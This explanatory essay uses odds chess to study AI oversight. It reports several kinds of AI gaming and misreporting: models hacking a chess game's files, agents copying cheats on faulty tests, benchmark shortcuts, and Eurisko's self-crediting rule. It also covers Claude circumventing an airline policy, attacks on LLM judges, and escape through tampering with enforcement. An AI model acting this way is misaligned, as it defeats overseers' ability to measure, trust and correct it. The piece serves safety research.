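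Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. But the word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Two systems already inclined to deceive the judge could cooperate instead, as Southampton's programs did in the prisoner's dilemma contest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore want to begin debate training before a system is misaligned enough to do that.

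## How large a gap in ability rules can offset

In the debate experiments, a critic often helped a weak judge, but how much varied with the models and the task. Chess allows a more direct measurement because players have long evened out unequal games by changing the scoring or removing some of the stronger side's pieces, and Elo ratings show how large a gap each change offsets.

### Draw odds

Under draw odds, a draw counts as a win for the weaker side. Suppose the stronger player wins 50% of games, draws 45% and loses 5%. Under ordinary scoring, that player gets 0.50 + 0.45/2 = 0.725 points per game, which corresponds to a gap of about 168 Elo points. Draw odds make the match even, because the weaker player's 5% wins and 45% draws now add up to 50%.

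Draw odds, which count a draw as a win for the weaker player, can offset a gap of at most 191 rating points if both players play as usual. They make a match even only when the stronger player wins exactly half the games. If all the other games are draws, the stronger player's ordinary score is 0.75, which corresponds to a 191-point gap. With fewer draws, the gap is smaller. For example, a player who wins 50%, draws 20% and loses 30% is only 70 points stronger. However, a weaker player who needs only a draw can aim for blocked positions, and the stronger player has to take risks to avoid them.

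In January 2008, Rybka played eight games at draw odds against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, so each draw counted as a win for Benjamin. He also moved first in every game. Rybka led only 3–2 after five games but won the last three, for a final score of 6–2. Under ordinary scoring, its six wins and two draws would have made the score 7–1. One of the draws lasted 139 moves and ended fifty moves after the last pawn move.

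In the forum thread *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (2022), Kaufman calculates Rybka's performance rating from this result. A score of 7 out of 8 corresponds to a gap of 338 points, and Kaufman adds 35 because Benjamin always had White, for a total of 373. Benjamin was rated about 2600, so Rybka performed at about 2973. The gap was nearly twice the most that draw odds can offset.

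### An amateur against Stockfish

Removing pieces can offset far larger gaps. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces missing. The blogger estimated their own FIDE rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games.

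| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | Games titotal describes | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few | 0% |
| Rook | About 50 | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 4 | About 50% |
| Queen | 10 | 90% |

By the Elo formula, a 90% score means the missing queen was worth about 2,800 points to titotal. The samples are small, but it doesn't take many games to distinguish a 90% score from a one-in-a-million score.

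titotal won at queen odds by avoiding obvious blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual values, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, it was 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and usually matters only late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

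### Engines trained to play with pieces missing

Stockfish was a poor test of how much a queen is worth, because its developers built it to play with all its pieces against opponents who make few mistakes. A program that gives odds starts from a losing position and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, explains that instead of playing the objectively best moves, such a program must keep the position tense and often has to give up even more material.

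The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero began adapting it to this task in late 2023. They first used a contempt setting, which made the program expect weaker replies. This worked fairly well with one knight missing, but the program played worse as they removed more pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the neural network had particular trouble without its bishops and seemed to play as if they were still on the board.

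The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman explains that they started from a strong existing network and trained each new network on 100,000 to 500,000 more games. In these games, Leela played with a piece missing against a network that imitated human players. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned how to play the side with the missing piece and how people tend to reply. The Go researchers had trained their attackers against KataGo in a similar way, although Leela was already superhuman at ordinary chess.

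A third improvement changed how the program looks ahead. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so a deep enough search rejects a trap that has a single good answer, even if most people would fall for it. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a search that stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position. From then on, it assumes that the opponent will choose each reply in proportion to how often the search had considered it up to that point. It continues to improve its own moves.

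Suppose a trap gives the program a 70% chance of winning if the opponent falls for it and 10% otherwise, while a quiet move gives 20%. A deep ordinary search finds the opponent's correct reply, so it values the trap at 10% and plays the quiet move. If the new search freezes the opponent's replies while 60% of them still fall for the trap, it values the trap at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% and sets it.

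Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more computation eventually made the program worse at odds chess, because it increasingly chose moves as if its opponent would make no mistakes. The new method fixed this problem, and Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online.

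These changes greatly reduced the value of titotal's extra queen. titotal was rated 1600 in rapid games on the chess site Lichess. In early 2024, when Leela relied on the contempt setting, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that Leela performed at about 1800 in rapid games on the site at queen odds. By the Elo formula, titotal would score 24% against such an opponent. By December 2024, the project estimated Leela's performance at queen odds at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. If those are also Lichess ratings, titotal would score at most about 9%, compared with 90% against Stockfish.

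### Leela's results against strong players

Knight odds give the clearest comparison between old and new programs. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result against grandmasters in games of moderate length was the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. The newly trained Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. If the grandmasters were equally strong, Leela performed about 400 Elo points better than Komodo Dragon.

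Later matches involved stronger players and larger handicaps. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura lost at knight odds. Kaufman, who runs the programs on home computers, gave most of the other results below in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The remaining two come from the Leela Chess Zero blog posts *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

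| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world no. 2 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | A few minutes | 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical (long games) | 3½–4½ |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | 17 players, average rating about 2170 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
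| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| Queen | Players rated above 3000 on Lichess for one-minute games | 1 minute | 363–83 |

Nakamura's match at rook odds also shows how two kinds of help can combine. Leela won seven games, Nakamura won two, and they drew five. With draw odds as well, where a draw counts as a win for Nakamura, the same games would have given a score of 7–7. But Leela often accepts a repetition when it is still far behind, and it might have played on if a draw had counted as a loss.

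The time limit matters almost as much as the missing pieces. In the Jerusalem event, Leela moved at blitz speed while its human opponents had 90 minutes each. Its performance rating at rook odds was 2321, compared with 2909 in earlier blitz games at the same odds against some of the world's top 50 players. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes the difference of about 600 points to the extra time, though the usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500. The true effect at rook odds may be closer to 500 too, since Leela performed at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, and lower-rated opponents more often accepted early draws.

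Even with plenty of time, players who started a rook ahead had to play very accurately to beat Leela. Nobody won at these odds with less than 97% accuracy, as Lichess measures it against Stockfish's preferred moves, and some players lost with over 90%.

Data from casual games probably exaggerate Leela's strength. The forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning often stop playing or choose a larger handicap, while those who lose keep trying. People also tend to copy Leela's fast play, which makes them play worse than usual. The Jerusalem organisers reduced both problems by paying for wins and draws and having everyone play at a fixed time.

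Based on that event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games against its engine, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. Top engines are rated about 3700, so a knight offsets roughly 1,100 points and a rook 1,300. These numbers are rough because engine ratings come from games against other engines, not against people. Even so, knight odds can offset a gap several times larger than draw odds can.

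### Why weaker players gain less from the same piece

A knight is worth that much only to a player who can use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated how large a skill gap a knight offsets at different levels of human play.

| Weaker player's rating | Gap that an extra knight offsets |
|---|---|
| About 2400 | About 1,000 points |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | About 50 |

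Starting with an extra knight makes little difference to weak chess players, because they often lose a knight by accident. Access to all of an AI system's work would likewise do little for an overseer who cannot tell which parts matter, though a more capable overseer could use it.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure such advantages directly. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past the overseer. They used the results to give each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system under oversight. They then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

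They expected three stages. A model below some level of general ability cannot play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability. Eventually it plays perfectly, and further gains in general ability no longer raise its rating.

They tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers and then 21. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the results showed all three stages. A model that finds the strategy cannot be beaten from a winning position, however capable its opponent is. If oversight could be made this simple, a gap in ability would stop mattering once the overseer had mastered the game.

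The oversight games were more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion and voting. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after reading arguments for each. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates and referees. The estimates below are for a system whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

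| Game | Overseer's estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Attackers improve much faster than reviewers |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, the overseen AI hardly does |

The estimate for Debate is far higher than the others but barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's lead over Wargames is weak evidence about which method gives an overseer more control.

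Engels and colleagues recommend oversight games that favour the overseer when both sides are equally capable and in which further ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. Backdoor Code meets only the first condition, because reviewers start with an advantage but attackers catch up as general ability rises. More capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their hidden flaws worked as intended. The working flaws were no harder to detect.

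Engels and colleagues got the estimates at 400 points by extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. They also instructed the models to act against the overseer but did not train them to do so. Leela's results show that an opponent trained for a situation can be much more dangerous than an equally strong one that is not.

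### When a chain of overseers helps

A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer for the next, and so on up to the target system. Each step is easier than overseeing a much stronger system directly, but every step has to succeed. The success rates above already assume that developers choose the best number of steps.

In the simplest version of the theory, a gain in general ability raises both sides' ratings in the oversight game by the same amount. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let L be the overseer's advantage, in Elo points, against an equally capable system. L measures the help that the rules give, much as the Elo value of a missing knight does. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

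p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − L)/400)]^(−n)

The overseer at each step faces a gap of only Δ/n, and L reduces it further. The formula gives these chances for a total gap of 1,000 points:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 24% | 72% | 86% |
| 400 points | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |

A chain can help a great deal when the rules strongly favour the overseer. Without such an advantage, the overseer is more likely to fail than succeed at even the smallest step, and each added step is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when L is zero, and also when the rules favour the other side heavily enough.

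When the researchers applied the theory to their four games, longer chains were best for larger gaps in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of ability, and a single step was best above that range. The overall chance of success still generally fell as the final system became more capable.

The formula treats the steps as independent. If successive models share a blind spot, as different versions of KataGo did, they may all miss the same problem. Developers also have to repeat the process for each new system. An overseer who succeeds 90% of the time has a 48% chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

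### Can an advantage in resources outweigh intelligence?

titotal played Stockfish to answer an argument about AI risk. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared a conflict between people and a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. The amateur cannot expect to win, so Miles saw little point in discussing how the game would go.

titotal replies that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it would still depend on them for electricity and computers, while they could draw on the world's armies. They might also have help from a less capable AI that they could control. titotal argues that at some level of disadvantage a task becomes too hard, however intelligent the player is. They accept that chess cannot show where that level lies, and that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent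 side.

Commenters on the essay objected that people would have this advantage only if they discovered the AI in time, and that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence. One also pointed out that strategy games often give computer players extra resources at the hardest settings, yet people still beat them regularly.

Leela's results support part of titotal's case. Benjamin beat it with an extra knight and enough time to think, and in long games an extra rook should be enough for players rated above about 2400. But the results also show that the original experiment was misleading, because titotal measured what a queen was worth against an engine that its developers had never prepared for such games. Two years later, according to Leela Chess Zero, a player needed to be close to international master strength, one level below grandmaster, just to break even against Leela at queen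 odds in blitz. A test of an AI safeguard could overestimate it in the same way if the AI in the test has not trained to defeat it.

The comparison with chess also depends on the handicap being enforced. Leela cannot put its queen back on the board, because the server rejects illegal moves and Leela cannot change the server. A capable AI in the real world may be able to act outside the rules, including by tampering with the systems that enforce them. Cutting an AI system off from the internet is like queen odds only while the restriction holds. Results from odds chess can help estimate how much an enforced restriction offsets a gap in ability, but not how likely the enforcement is to work.

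### Chess advisers that may want the player to lose

In odds chess, the weaker player can see the whole board, but an overseer may have to rely on a stronger system to explain what is happening, without knowing whether the explanation is honest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed, but did not run, an experiment on this problem.

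In the proposed experiment, a player faces an opponent of similar strength and receives suggestions from an AI adviser that is far better than both. The adviser's goal is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which adviser they have. The probabilities are set so that ignoring every suggestion is better than following every one, and the experiment would test whether a careful player can do better than by ignoring them all.

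Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone, 90% by always obeying a friendly adviser and 5% by always obeying a deceptive one. Always obeying beats playing alone only if the adviser has more than a 53% chance of being friendly. If the player instead follows only advice they understand, and this lowers the win rate with a friendly adviser to 75% but raises it with a deceptive one to 40%, then listening beats playing alone whenever the chance of a friendly adviser is above 29%.

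Miller and colleagues wanted to train AI systems in all the roles to find how low an adviser's chance of being friendly must fall before players ignore it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for overseers than one of 20%. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so the researchers could check whether the advice made a difference. They would also have to discount positions where the player was almost certain to lose, because the player would risk little there by trusting anyone.

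The best move in a position can look strange even to a good player, and a deceptive adviser could make any argument for it that a friendly one could. So a friendly adviser might have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. In that case, the player's own ability would limit how much even a perfect adviser could help.

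## AI systems that find loopholes in their own rules

Leela plays on a server that enforces the rules of chess. AI systems that write code or deal with customers often work under looser control. They follow written instructions, and a program or another AI model grades the result. Some can access the files that hold the score. If a developer asks such a system to make a program run faster, it could take three kinds of shortcut.

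- It can use the wording of the task, for example by removing a slow feature that nobody told it to keep.
- It can exploit a flaw in the grader. If the grader times the program on the same inputs as a practice run, the system can store the answers and look them up.
- It can tamper with the referee or the record, for example by editing the file that holds the measured time.

Clearer instructions would save the feature, fresh inputs would defeat the stored answers, and a locked file would protect the time.

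### Eurisko's fleets in the Traveller contests

Traveller is a science-fiction game with hundreds of pages of rules. In its fleet contest, players spent an imaginary trillion credits on up to 100 warships, then fought one another. In July 1981, Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat won the national championship with the help of a learning program called Eurisko. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), he had never played the game before.

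The battles left little room for tactics, so the designs usually decided them, as Lenat (1983), in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, explains. He started Eurisko with about twenty large ships. Most other entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had calculated that about twenty giant ships would be best. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles, and turned the results into rules of thumb for the next version. After some 10,000 battles, it had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Lenat describes how a typical contest battle went:

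| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Some of the design relied on quirks of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before.

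After a lifeboat survived a simulated battle, Eurisko also included in its fleet a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, this ship would hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start again. Lenat could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent surrendered without firing. The small ship worked like a fortress in chess, except that this game had no move limit to turn the deadlock into a draw.

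The organisers knew about the problem. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of changes for the next season, mentions games that had run for 550 rounds without a result. Housman, who ran some of the contests, proposed banning repairs, limiting the supply of missiles, and giving a lucky roll a chance to hit any ship. A commenter on the draft warned that another proposed change might cause disputes because of how it interacted with the existing combat rules.

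The organisers banned repairs and announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 championship. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time for Eurisko the year before. But Eurisko had also learned a general strategy of choosing designs almost as extreme as the rules allowed. Its new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, and it won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the contest if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

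Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, because each morning he had removed its bad ideas and rewarded its good ones. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* points out that he never released the source code, so nobody can check that split. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so people could find some of the same loopholes without Eurisko.

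### A way around an airline's policy

In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in a written policy while acting as an airline's customer-service agent. The test came from τ2-bench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents help simulated customers while following company rules. The airline did not let basic economy passengers change flights, but it let every passenger change cabin, and it let passengers in other cabins change flights.

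Claude therefore upgraded the passenger first, then changed the flights. Sometimes it also proposed returning the passenger to basic economy at the end. Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) also describes a second route, in which Claude cancelled the booking and made a new one. Like the debtor who moves money into a pension before going bankrupt, Claude used permitted steps to reach a result the rules were meant to prevent.

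The correct response under the benchmark was a refusal, so these answers counted as failures. Claude was not gaming its score, because using the loophole lowered it. In its reasoning, Claude had noted the distress of a customer whose relative had died.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade a legitimate solution, though it adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking. The system card is more guarded and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, asks whom the model should be aligned to, since the customer and the airline wanted different things. A passenger who pays for a better cabin and stays in it has bought a right that the airline sells to anyone, but one who upgrades, changes flights and then downgrades has obtained a flexible basic economy ticket, which the airline had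 decided not to sell.

Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, and the models' scores rose:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections also fixed other mistakes, so the loopholes explain only part of the rise. Still, the original test made Opus 4.5 look no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though Opus was about ten points ahead.

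Anthropic removed the behaviour by stating in the policy that the aim was to prevent any change to a booking, by whatever route. This in effect added a broad standard to a precise rule, and it worked because Claude followed the purpose once it was stated.

### A constant answer that topped the leaderboards

Clearer instructions don't help if the judge misreads the answer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three leaderboards on which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. They submitted "null models", programs that ignored the question and always returned the same text, for which a human judge would have given no credit.

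| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified result at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, an unverified entry had reached 78.5%, and it stayed slightly ahead of the null model on the unadjusted win rate.

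Constant answers that contained self-praise or a request to be picked won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so GPT-4 confused it with the real question and answers. A handwritten version won 76.8% on AlpacaEval, and automated trial and error raised this to 86.5%. The researchers did that tuning on other questions, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped them.

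People designed this attack, so it is evidence about the judge, not about what AI models tend to do. But a model could find such a weakness by chance during training, as the attacker that beat KataGo did.

Developers have since improved some judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o still accepted answers consisting only of punctuation in up to 35% of cases, while judges trained to reject such answers almost never accepted them. More general protection has proved harder. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences and found that no single defence offered the best balance of security, usefulness and cost. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still describes judges as broadly vulnerable and reports that rewording a judge's instructions can shift its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. Many of these tests used models that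 developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may not apply to the newest judges.

### What audits of agent benchmarks found

Judges that run code can have flaws too. A coding benchmark asked an AI agent to write a winning program for Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that information left over in the evaluator created a loophole.

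*Digital Red Queen* (2026), which also has AI models write Core War programs, averages each battle over 20 simulations with random starting positions, so a program that depends on one arrangement gains little. The models still exploited edge cases in the simulator, such as numbers that grew extremely large, and the researchers had to modify the code.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of AI agents working on 15 benchmarks. They counted a shortcut only if the benchmark made it available, the agent's work reflected it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it did not count.

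The rate of shortcuts was highest on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where 331 of 494 successful attempts (67%) relied on one. Those 331 were about a third of all 960 attempts. Most of these agents had found the paper behind the question and copied its answer. Another benchmark, AutoLab, also had a rate of 67%, but in only 36 records. The rates on the other benchmarks were 22% or lower, and the auditors found no cases on five of them. These rates are not estimates of how common shortcuts are in general, because the auditors had preselected suspicious records for five benchmarks.

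Searching for a paper may not break any rule. The fault is in the test, which is supposed to measure original reasoning but gives full marks for looking up the answer. In Frontier Science, answers that closely followed the source scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

In another case, a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission, although the agent had no strategy for earning them. Shao and colleagues also built examples to see what an audit might miss. One task was to identify the causes and effects in a set of data, but the benchmark listed causes before their effects. A program whose code looked ordinary used this order to score 0.639 instead of 0.018.

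The auditors used an AI model, GPT-5.5, as their main judge, with checks against the original records. In a sample that people had also labelled, 29 of the 31 cases it flagged were real, but it missed 9 of the 38 real cases. The rates could therefore be too low.

Developers have started to check for these problems before publishing scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two new coding models, says that all four agent benchmarks used to test them let agents find solutions online or in a project's history. The developers removed the history, checked the models' runs, and found no significant cheating.

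### Tampering with the score and the board

Eurisko also produced an early example of tampering. It rated its rules of thumb by how useful they had been, and one new rule soon reached 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat was excited until he saw that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery.

This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put some of the code where the rest of Eurisko could not modify it.

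*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) examines SWE-bench, a widely used test in which AI systems repair real software. The submitted code could alter the environment in which the grader ran its tests, and the grader accepted the results reported there. The researchers built a submission that could pass almost every task by changing those results, without repairing anything.

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether language models would tamper with a chess game. The models had to beat Stockfish, which was far stronger than any of them. They entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the game's files, and wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad. Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, gives the rates from hundreds of games per model:

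| Model | Tried to hack the game without a hint | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | None |
| o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B-Preview | None | None |

In one game, o1-preview changed the stored position to one it was winning, and Stockfish resigned. Some models also used a copy of Stockfish to choose moves, according to Fortune (2025). Using an engine this way is cheating in human chess, but it doesn't tamper with the board or the result.

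The wording of the task seems to have mattered. It described the opponent as a "powerful" chess engine, and according to The Decoder, the researchers suspected that this word was enough to start o1-preview changing files. The effect of more direct hints is clearer, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack the game only after the researchers suggested it.

### How cheating spreads among agents

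AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so when one agent takes a shortcut, others can copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions banned changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report it. Most experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

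When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats that agents saw, using three models:

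| Model | No cheats seen | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat. In all 84 cases where it saw one marked as accepted, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. This suggests that the example shows agents code that passes, and that an "accepted" label also makes the cheat look permitted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the label must have made a difference.

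Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to new work. When agents moved to a second problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

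These experiments show that cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and gave every agent a test it could not pass honestly. An agent with a solvable task would have less reason to cheat.

### Do more capable models do this more?

To exploit a loophole, a model has to notice it, choose to use it and then succeed in using it. Greater ability should help with the first and last steps, but it need not make the choice more likely. In the chess study, R1's attempts to hack the game all failed, while about one in six of o1-preview's succeeded. But o1, the finished version of o1-preview, made no attempts without a hint.

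In more recent measurements, the rate of exploit attempts doesn't rise or fall steadily with ability either. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, checked 2,912 runs by 14 models and found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of them, or 1.3%. Argon, a model in the middle of the ranking, had the highest rate, at 5.3%. If every model had the same number of runs, 11 of those 38 runs were Argon's.

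In the Frontier Science audit, GPT-5.5 relied on shortcuts in 65% of its successful attempts and Kimi K2.6 in 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rankings can change with the task. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's own tests, however, found no copying by Claude Opus 5.5.

Low reported rates of shortcuts call for some caution because people can count only the shortcuts they detect. Shao and colleagues judge that the rarer shortcuts are also harder to spot, since the resulting work can look competent. They recommend repeating an audit whenever the models change, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that earlier models missed.

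### Is this cheating or ingenuity?

One reader of Schneier's post thought the chess models had worked out what game they were really playing and won it without breaking any rules. Their instructions were to win, and o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that this did not necessarily mean winning fairly.

This view fits Eurisko's fleets well. All the players could read the same rules, Lenat was trying to win, and the organisers could change the rules afterwards. As Lenat pointed out, most of the tricks had little to do with real naval warfare, so finding them did no harm outside the game.

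People who give instructions rely on expectations they don't state. Someone who asks for a win at chess expects the system to win by playing chess, just as someone who asks a worker to carry boxes expects the worker not to break a vase in the way. A reasonable test is whether the person who set the task would accept the result after seeing how the system achieved it. Many airlines might accept an upgrade that the passenger paid for, but few people would accept a chess win that came from editing the board.

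The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though their instructions explicitly banned the cheat, so ambiguous instructions cannot excuse them either. Eurisko is also a more worrying example than its fleets alone suggest, because it produced a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. The ships and the rule both scored well by Eurisko's own measure.

### Better graders

Defenses have so far worked most clearly against tampering. In OWE-Bench, no attempt to alter the grader raised a score, because the final check used a clean copy of the code that the agents could not reach. Eight other attempts earned some credit, and the researchers set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

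A separate grader can still reward the wrong work. *Harmony Harness* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly rewrite the software around an AI model to improve its test results. One version earned a perfect but meaningless safety score. Such a program can write the test cases into itself, or edit the grader if it has access. The paper therefore relies on tests that the program never sees while it is improving.

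Shao and colleagues recommend a different repair for each kind of weakness they found:

| What the agent can use | Repair |
|---|---|
| Published answers | Remove clues to the source and make the solutions impossible to find |
| Hidden files | Keep them physically separate from the agent's workspace |
| Predictable test data | Hide or vary the settings that generate it |
| Repeated feedback on the score | Limit how much the feedback reveals |
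| A weak scoring program | Check submissions, reset the program after each run, and try to break it |

*CANN Bench* (2026) measures how fast AI-written code runs on specialised chips. To guard against loopholes, it gives credit for speed only if the output is valid and the evaluator can trace the measured time to the submitted code.

Even with secret tests, an agent still does better by submitting something than by honestly reporting failure, as in the earlier bug-fixing example. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could only fail the test or give up.

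### Changed instructions

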